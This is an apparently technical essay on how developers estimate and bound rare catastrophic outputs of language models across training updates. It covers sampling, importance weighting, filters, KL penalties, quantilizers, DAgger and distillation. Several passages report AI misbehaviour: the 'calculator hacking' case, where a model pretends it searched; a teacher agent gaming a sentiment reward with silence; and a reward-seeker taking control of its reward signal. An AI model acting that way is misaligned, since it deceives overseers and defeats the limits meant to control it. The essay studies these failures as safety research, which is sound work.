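Suppose a model writes a garbled prefix in 1 output out of 10,000 and an ordinary prefix in the rest. It commits a breach after one in a million ordinary prefixes and one in ten garbled ones. That makes about 11 breaches per million outputs, ten of them after garbled prefixes. The developer then trains the model on mathematics. As a side effect, it now writes garbled prefixes in 1 output out of 100, though it continues any given prefix exactly as before. The total rises to about 1,000 breaches per million outputs. If the developer tests the new model on prefixes saved from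 the old one, however, the measured rate is still about 11 per million.

Even a small update can push the chance of a breach far above its limit. Suppose the limit is one in a million. If an update moves the distribution of whole outputs by a total variation distance of 0.001, the chance of a breach can rise by as much as 0.001, which is a thousand times the limit. Developers often restrain this movement by penalising departures from a reference model.

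OpenAI has measured how much old prefixes distort a forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real use, and compared the predictions with how often it did after release.

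Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

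So between two successive chat models, the change in prefixes seems to be a modest problem for misbehaviour common enough to be counted. But the new model wrote only one reply, after a conversation partly written by users. The results are therefore weak evidence about an agent that works alone for 100,000 tokens and writes nearly the whole prefix itself. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results don't show robustness to sudden changes in what models can do.

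Training can also introduce misbehaviour that nobody has thought to include in B. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release, but it was fairly common.

### Three million clean outputs

If the true chance of a breach is p, then n independent outputs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a developer tests n outputs and finds no breach. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

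(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

| Limit per output | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 20 billion | 60 billion |

The last row shows the limit that would keep the chance of at least one breach in a billion outputs to about 5%. Testing that limit would take as many outputs as ChatGPT produces in 24 days.

Many models that meet the limit would still fail the test. If a model's true breach rate is one in two million, half the limit, a sample of 3 million outputs will contain no breaches only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the model needs a breach rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. The developer can allow one breach in the sample, but then needs about 4.7 million outputs.

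All of this applies to one set of weights. Repeating the test after each of 1,000 updates would take 3 billion outputs, or 3 trillion tokens at 1,000 tokens per output. The developer could test only the finished model, which would take far fewer outputs but give no assurance during training, when the model may already be running code or using real tools. If the finished model fails, the developer must also start the count again after any further training.

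Rare breaches are also hard to train away. If one output in a million is a breach and each update uses 10,000 sampled outputs, about 99% of updates contain no breach to learn from. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* identifies this as a main obstacle to a simple safety plan, in which one process searches for inputs that cause catastrophes while another trains the model to avoid them.

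### A fixed number that nobody can compute

The developer has the weights and the sampling program, so nothing about the model is hidden. For a given prompt x, the chance of a breach is an exact sum:

P(B | x) = Σ Q(y | x), over every output y in B

The developer's uncertainty about this sum is logical uncertainty, like a model's about an unfinished multiplication. One could find the number by working backwards. Let g be the chance of a breach given the text so far. For a finished text, g is 1 or 0. For an unfinished one,

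g(prefix) = Σ Q(token | prefix) × g(prefix + token)

with one term for each token in the vocabulary. The small version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so as Yang and colleagues calculate, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. A computer that evaluated a billion billion texts per second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years. Many of these texts have negligible probability, but one can't skip them all safely, since a rare breach may consist entirely of such texts.

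A developer could watch g, the chance of a breach given the text so far, during generation and stop the model in time if it rose, but would first have to find g. That is no easier than the original problem, because g before the first token is the overall chance of a breach.

### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a deliberately simple case. They estimated how often, on random inputs, a particular token would be the top choice of language models with one to four layers. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The best methods were forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs that trigger the token and then correct the estimate for the bias this search introduces.

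These methods can fail dangerously by estimating the probability of a rare output as zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens for the rarest tokens because the search finds no input that triggers them. Wu and Hilton's evaluation adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Another of their methods tends to overestimate rare events, and Parulekar and Liu found that it could score best when underestimates carry a heavier penalty. That seems the right priority for a safety limit, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model, whereas an overestimate leads to extra testing.

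That case involves only one token and no random sampling, so it avoids the build-up of errors in long texts. To estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a fixed question, Angell and colleagues first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always took the most likely token, but when sampled, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

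To avoid so much sampling, they altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, and then weighted the results:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × Q(yᵢ) / A(yᵢ)

Here A is the altered model's distribution, the yᵢ are k answers sampled from it, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then one in a million, and a few hundred samples from the altered model are enough to find several harmful answers. In the experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

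The weights become unstable in long texts because each is a product of one ratio per token. If the two models differ by only 1% at every token, so that each ratio is 1.01, the product after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. The sample can also miss a kind of breach that the original model writes but the altered model almost never does. The estimate is then usually too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

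Yang and colleagues trained the altered model's weights to make the rare event common while keeping the ratios stable. They tested this method on over 300 events, with independently estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 and a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was particular tokens appearing, with a probability below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. If the estimate was one in 10 million, the true probability could therefore be about one in 600,000.

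In principle, a developer can reuse the altered model's samples after an update by recalculating Q for each one. But if the update introduced a new kind of breach, the old samples may contain no examples of it.

Liu and colleagues avoid the altered model by drawing more samples from the prefixes that seem likely to lead to a breach. Suppose 100 outputs are in progress, each with a weight of 0.01, and the model's internal activations suggest that two are heading for a breach. The method replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy that ends in a breach adds 0.0004 to the estimate instead of 0.01. It cuts the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. The estimate is correct on average even if the activations predict breaches poorly, but individual estimates then vary widely. A run that finds no breaches still gives an estimate of zero.

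Jones and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, extrapolated from small tests to large deployments. They calculated the chance of unwanted behaviour for each query in a test set and looked at the ten riskiest. On a suitable double-logarithmic scale, the highest risk rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extended the line. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easy to compute. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test set, which won't be true of users looking for weaknesses.

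Estimates can be much more precise when failures are less rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on failure-prone inputs and reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Limits for serious misuse are likely to be far below those rates.

### Working from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to replace much of this sampling with calculation. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate their separate probabilities with about 3 million samples in total, then multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. But if the three conditions always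 occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

The group has made such calculations work in simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks the statistics of the activations from layer to layer without running any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method's error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than sampling's with the same amount of computation, and the advantage grew as events became rarer. But these networks were untrained, with random weights and random inputs, and they didn't feed their outputs back in as a language model does.

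Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a longer-term plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. The estimate would be available at every update, which sampling can't provide. But training against an estimate favours weights that make the estimate wrong, so the plan requires an estimator that stays accurate under this kind of training.

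### Filtering tokens

A program can prevent a model's output from breaking some kinds of rules. In constrained decoding, the program works out at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. Developers use this to make output follow a formal grammar, such as that of a programming language. The guarantee holds after every training update because the grammar doesn't depend on the model's weights.

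The filter also changes the probabilities of the valid texts. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a model that writes every string of five binary digits with equal probability. The rule is that a string starting with 0 must continue with 0s, while a string starting with 1 may continue in any way. That leaves 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But the filter allows both digits at the first step, and the model picks 0 half the time. The filter then forces four more 0s, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

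*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct adjustment:

new probability = old probability × h(prefix + token) / h(prefix)

where h is the chance that the unfiltered model would finish the text validly. Before the first digit, h is 17/32. After a 0 it is 1/16, so the new probability of starting with 0 is ½ × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17, as it should be. For a real language model, h is another sum over all possible continuations, which nobody can compute.

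The alternative is to let the model finish, discard invalid texts and try again. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that this keeps the valid texts in the right proportions but can take any number of attempts. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead keeps the filter on during reinforcement learning and scores the model on complete filtered texts. The model can then learn to avoid opening tokens that are valid but lead to poor texts.

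Filters can't enforce limits that have no formal definition, such as the one on weapons advice. They can block a chemical's name, but the model can describe the chemical instead. A filter designed for another purpose can even cause a breach. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time and gives a numbered list of instructions 0.1% of the time. If every refusal starts with a word, a filter that allows only numbered lists removes the refusals at the first token and rescales the 0.1% to 100%.

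## Does a penalty for departing from a reference model bound behaviour?

When a filter can't enforce a limit on behaviour, a developer can start with a model that already behaves acceptably and penalise departures from it during further training. If the trained model stays close enough to the original, measurements of the original may still apply.

### Reward minus a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an output, a program or another model gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward is rarely a perfect measure of what the developer wants, and a model trained on reward alone may learn to exploit its errors. The usual remedy, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is to maximise

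average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model, π_ref, is often the version that developers fine-tuned on example answers before reinforcement learning began. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory and names Ziegler and colleagues (2019) among those who adapted it to language models.

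By the chain rule, the KL divergence between whole outputs is a sum over tokens. The training program therefore charges each sampled token

β × (ln π(token | prefix) − ln π_ref(token | prefix))

while the reward usually arrives once, at the end. If the reference gives a token 30% and the model now gives it 60%, the token costs 0.69β. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the same sum to turn a limit on each token's divergence into a limit on the whole text's.

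The prefixes in this sum come from the model's own samples, so the penalty covers prefixes that log loss on real text never measures. The developer can compute the penalty because the reference model gives probabilities after any prefix, though those probabilities may be unreliable when the prefix is strange.

For a fixed β, the ideal result of training has a simple form. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, starts from this classical solution:

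new probability of an output = old probability × e^((reward − c)/β)

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose forbidden outputs have a total probability of one in a million under the reference, and a faulty reward function gives them a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Their new probability is 2.2% with β = 0.1 and 99.8% with β = 0.05. The jump occurs because making a one-in-a-million event certain requires a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, from the reference. The penalty for this divergence is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which exceeds the reward of 1, but only 0.69 at β = 0.05.

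So even with β fixed, how far the model moves depends on how much reward is available. If the reward correctly scored forbidden outputs below other outputs, the same formula would make them rarer.

### What a total of K nats permits

Suppose the developer does manage to hold the total divergence to K nats. Let p be the chance of some event, such as a breach, under the reference, and q its chance after training. Sorting all outputs into those with the event and those without can only reduce the KL divergence. *ThinkSafe* (2026) demonstrates this by splitting the divergence into a part between the two groups and a part within each, neither of which can be negative. Keeping only the first part gives

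K ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

On the right, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is never below −ln 2, and (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) is never below zero. What remains is K ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, so

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

For p = one in a million and K = 1, this gives a limit of 12.3%. Solving the first inequality numerically gives a tighter limit of 9.5%, which the table uses. A model can reach this tighter limit by raising the probability of every forbidden output by one factor and lowering the probability of every other output by another.

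| Total KL (nats) | Highest new probability, if it was one in a million | If it was one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |

The last row shows the total departure, 10 nats, that a model could reach in a 1,000-token answer if it departs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, half the error from the misplaced slash in the coin-toss language. Using a reference that breaches a thousand times less often lowers the limit on the breach rate only from 76% to 52%. To guarantee that training at most doubles a one-in-a-million breach rate, the total would have to stay below 0.0000004 nats.

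These are worst cases, but other standard bounds are even looser for rare events. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the rise in harm by √(2K). With K = 0.01, that bound is 14 percentage points, compared with 0.16% in the table.

The same inequality gives the minimum divergence needed for useful learning, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it this way to mathematics problems. Raising a model's success on one question from 1% to 90% takes at least 3.8 nats on that question. But 3.8 nats would also allow the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 32%. A budget that allows this much learning is therefore too large to strictly limit rare events by itself.

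Some developers average the penalty over the length of the output, as in *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for designing catalysts. The total can then grow with length. An average of 0.01 nats per token is 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, far more than the 13.8 needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce copying of copyrighted text, limits the total instead. It tracks the divergence at each token during generation and carries any unused allowance over to later tokens. This enforces K without relying on β, but the limits in the table still apply.

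### Capping the ratio

KL divergence is an average, so a rare output can become many times likelier while adding little to it. One could instead cap how many times likelier any output may become, as Jessica Taylor's quantilizers do. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction, say the best 1%.

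A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of its base distribution can make no action more than 100 times as likely as it was, so a one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in 10,000. Expected harm of any kind is also at most 100 times the base level, even if nobody has said which actions are harmful. The quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, but a limit of 4.6 nats on KL divergence alone would allow the same event to reach a probability of 38%.

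The cap has to cover whole outputs, however, because increases per token multiply, as do the weights used to estimate rare outputs. If each token's probability can rise by 1% relative to the reference model, the probability of a 1,000-token output can rise by a factor of about 21,000, so a one-in-a-million output can reach 2.1%. To cap the factor for the whole output at 100, each token's increase would have to be limited to 0.46%. For an agent's run of 100,000 tokens, the limit would be 0.0046%.

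The same problem arises with repeated decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers handle these poorly. Choosing from the top 10% in each of three decisions can make a particular combination 1,000 times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions, but it generalises a version of quantilization that assumes harm arises independently at each step. That assumption fails for an agent that deletes a folder after a failed copy, because the harm comes from the combination of the two events.

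The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. If people cause some harm once in 1,000 actions, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of their actions may cause it 10% of the time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the reward can underestimate true performance. Without such a limit, pure imitation has the best guarantee.

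Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, training them on the higher-scoring human demonstrations. In the pinball task, for example, a player can collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

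### Close to an imitation

Both kinds of limit are relative to the reference. Even if the reference learned from people whom the developer trusts, a model close to the reference need not be close to those people, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

The misplaced slash in the coin-toss language is an example of this problem if the trusted people are the writers of real text. They never write this slash, but the imitation gives it a 2% chance, which barely raises its log loss. A model that keeps this 2% chance through further training does not diverge from the imitation, so it incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

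More data can remove such errors in familiar situations. In a new situation, the data don't show what the people would do, so a well-calibrated imitator has to leave some probability on many actions. Suppose an assistant trained on years of an accountant's emails receives the first request ever to move the firm's money abroad. A good forecast gives some probability to complying, refusing and phoning the bank. A model trained for reward can then concentrate on whichever of these scores highest, with little increase in KL divergence.

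Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an idealised Bayesian imitator based on Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that might describe the people's behaviour, gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and adjusts the weights as it sees data. Let E be an event that has never happened before, U the utility function that the agent maximises, and v any target below the best achievable expected utility. Their Theorem 1 states that when E happens, some policy achieves more than v while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, stays below

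ln 2 × (d + L(U) + L(E) + L(v × h)) nats

L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, h is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a policy. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit that is still true.)

The proof pairs every program that describes the people with a modified copy that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the copy starts with 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until E, so earlier data can't change that ratio. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict these people will now pursue reward.

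The imitator thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The total divergence can't exceed ln(2^Δ) = Δ ln 2, however long the policy runs. With Δ = 10, the factor is 1/1,024 and the total divergence is at most about 6.9 nats.

Training data help only by including simple events that had never happened before. Others always remain, such as the first message of a new decade, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could imitate people perfectly until such an event occurs, using none of the departure from the reference model that the penalty allows. The result matters if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal.

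They don't conclude that another distance would be better than KL divergence. Under a limit on total variation distance, the best policy raises the probability of only the reward-maximising actions, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

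Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model has this weakness by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference model. After each reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

They first tried an ordinary per-token penalty but had trouble setting its strength. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to do so stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed budget for the whole conversation. They did four runs with a budget of 10 nats and three with 20 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

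When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then usually said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral itself gave further empty turns a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't switch completely to empty replies, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats on a partial switch.

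In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the same total divergence budget left silence about as frequent at 10 nats and made it more frequent at 20. Because the same budget was spread over more tokens, a developer who looked only at the average divergence per token would have thought the longer conversations were closer to normal.

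If an agent can follow a strategy with certainty while diverging from Mixtral by only 10 nats, the strategy must have had a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. Their estimate is a guess, since nobody counted such conversations, and the web does contain broken transcripts with blank turns.

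The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small budget for departing from the reference model to lock a language model into simple, unhuman behaviour. It doesn't test whether a reward-maximising program is simple enough for the theorem to matter, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

### How large the constants are

The theorem's significance depends on the size of Δ. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary computer text. A program that searches over policies and applies Bayes' rule would need far more than that in any familiar programming language. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the policy could diverge from the reference model by up to 693 nats, and the theorem would give no reason to distrust a 20-nat budget for a single answer.

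For a long-running agent, however, an allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore more relevant to per-token penalties on long runs than to tight limits on short ones.

Real language models also don't weigh every possible program. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it is a warning about models that reason more carefully than today's. That is reasonable, but the theorem only shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that turns up in samples, so it will never find a behaviour with a starting probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ unless the model can get there through intermediate steps that each earn more reward. Training could reach the silent teacher this way, because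 a few empty turns already made the next one more likely.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, an imitator that keeps only the hypotheses about the trusted people that remain plausible. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns, rather than averaging over them. If one hypothesis gives replying a 70% probability and forwarding the message 30%, and another gives them 90% and 10%, the imitator replies 70% of the time, forwards 10% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 20%.

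If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. A model's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a budget that limits divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the people. If the people would never do something, no model within a finite budget will do it either. For things they do rarely, the earlier table still applies, and a budget of 10 nats could allow the probability of a one-in-a-million action to rise to 76%.

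The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over all time is finite. The probability could therefore fall as 1/√t, for example, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version of Cohen and colleagues' scheme. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. The scheme would also keep a model from doing useful things that no person would do.

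### When the reward has extreme errors

The penalty can also fail when the reference model is fine but the reward is occasionally hugely wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as true value plus an error. Whether the penalty works then depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

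The construction raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to about 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, whatever t is. The table, calculated from this construction, compares a heavy-tailed reward distribution, where the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| t | New chance of a reward above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
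|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, the model can gain the same reward with almost no divergence. Raising the new probability to M/t instead lifts the average reward above any chosen M, and the divergence still approaches zero. The model behaves as before in nearly all its outputs, so its true value hardly changes, and the extra reward comes from rare outputs whose rewards are far too high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. Such a model might look normal in tests and still break a strict limit on its behaviour.

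*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a similar construction for forecasts of rare losses. By its formula, two distributions can be within 0.00002 nats of each other even though the loss exceeded once in a million cases is 13.8 under one and differs by 5 under the other.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Independence is a strong condition. Suppose the reward is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. Selecting the answers with the highest rewards then favours mediocre answers whose rewards are too high by chance, even though the errors average zero and have light tails.

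They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and mostly found light tails. An automated search for texts with extreme rewards also found little to exploit. Using its best text in 1% of outputs would increase the divergence from the reference model by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. Rewards limited to a fixed range, such as a pass or fail from a program's tests, can't have heavy tails. Heavy tails are more worrying for rewards like trading profit, where extreme values are real and clipping them would train an agent to ignore large losses.

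### Penalties in recent training

Some recent reasoning models were trained without a KL penalty to a base model, although in 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two such projects from 2025, by Hu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues argued that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. Without the penalty (β = 0), the objective does not refer to the original model.

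Other recent work keeps the penalty, often to stabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it made a standard method collapse when rewards were rare, with errors rising during training. But that penalty measured divergence from the snapshot of the model that had generated the latest data. Zhang also measures divergence from the recent version that produced each sample, and uses no separate reference model. *Towards Native Intelligence* (2026) trains a model for mobile networks and replaces the reference with the current model at each saved checkpoint.

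If the reference model is updated after each round of training, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. For example, if each round allows a KL divergence of 1 nat from the latest reference and the probability of a breach starts at one in a million, the first round can raise that probability to 9.5%, the second to 68% and the third to 100%. The model is then at least 13.8 nats from the original.

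## Does training on the model's own outputs solve the problem?

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model, but it doesn't teach the model what to write after a mistake. Developers can try to teach this with on-policy training, which uses outputs sampled from the model being trained. The training prefixes then include the model's own mistakes, but a person or an automated system has to judge what should follow them.

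### An expert labels the learner's situations

In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), Ross and colleagues give that job to the expert:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a learner to copy the recorded actions.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain the learner on all of it, and return to step 2.

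The expert can also do some of the driving in early rounds, because a poor learner spends much of its time in situations a better one would never reach.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A learner trained only on the expert's laps fell just as often when given more of them, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, learners trained on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's learners also got stuck in early rounds, but they then received labels for those positions.

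After roughly T rounds on a task of T steps, at least one of the learners is guaranteed to do well in the situations it reaches itself. Its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where u is again the most that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over, and ε is the error rate of the best single learner on all the situations collected. The bound is therefore useful only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and one learner can handle all those situations. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

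*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method still works with a modern network. The paper trains a model with 600 million parameters to find the passages needed to answer a question. The model retrieves one passage at a time and adds each to its next query, so a wrong passage stays in the query much as a wrong token stays in a prefix. On questions that need four passages, 70% of the queries at the third step already contained a wrong one. No extra labelling was needed, because the dataset lists the right passages for each question. The table shows how often three versions of the model, tested on the same queries, found a missing passage next.

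| Wrong passages in the query | Trained on correct queries only | Half its own queries, collected once | Half its own queries, collected again each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

Almost all of the gain is in recovery. Some of the remaining gap between the top row and the others comes from harder questions. To measure the harm done by the wrong passages themselves, Qiu and colleagues deleted them from the queries. Success rose from 20.8% to 32.1% for the model trained on correct queries, but only from 33.1% to 35.3% for the one trained on regularly refreshed queries, so that training had removed most of the harm.

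Inserting random wrong passages into correct queries gave about half of the overall improvement. Most of the rest came from collecting new queries in every round, since the model's mistakes change as it learns. These comparisons used one training run per version.

### Training without an expert

No expert is available to continue every strange sentence a language model might write, so Bengio and colleagues tried to train models without one, using a method called scheduled sampling. At each position, the training program randomly adds either the real token or one sampled from the model to the prefix. The target is always the next token of the original text. Training begins with real tokens only and gradually moves towards sampled ones.

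Training on sampled prefixes can teach the model wrong continuations, because the target tokens still come from the real text. Suppose a language has only two texts, H H and T T, which are equally common. If the real text is T T and the model samples H for the first position, training teaches it to write T after H, which no real text does. When half of the first tokens are sampled, the model that best fits this objective writes H after H only 75% of the time. When all of them are sampled, it does so 50% of the time, and the prefix has no effect on its prediction.

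Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this is a general fault. The best solution under this training objective lies between the true distribution and one in which each token depends only on its position. A network could therefore approach it by counting how many tokens it has written, and more data wouldn't help. Such a model may recover well from its mistakes, but only because it relies less on what it has written.

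Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image captioning contest. Huszár suspected that it worked because training had stopped before reaching the faulty optimum. Lamb and colleagues accepted his objection to the method a year later.

Huszár proposed, as an ideal, minimising the KL divergence from the model to real text, which is an average over the model's own samples. But calculating it requires each sample's probability under the true distribution of real text, which nobody knows.

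### A teacher scores every token

On-policy distillation replaces the unknown real probabilities with those of a teacher model. The student writes a text, the teacher computes its own probability for each token after the same prefix, and training reduces

KL(student ‖ teacher) = average over the student's texts of Σ ln [student's probability / teacher's probability]

If the student assigns a token a probability of 20% and the teacher assigns it 0.1%, sampling that token adds ln 200, or 5.3 nats, to the sum. The teacher can also score the tokens that follow, so the student is trained on prefixes that real text doesn't contain. Those scores can be wrong, however, because the teacher may also have had little training on such prefixes.

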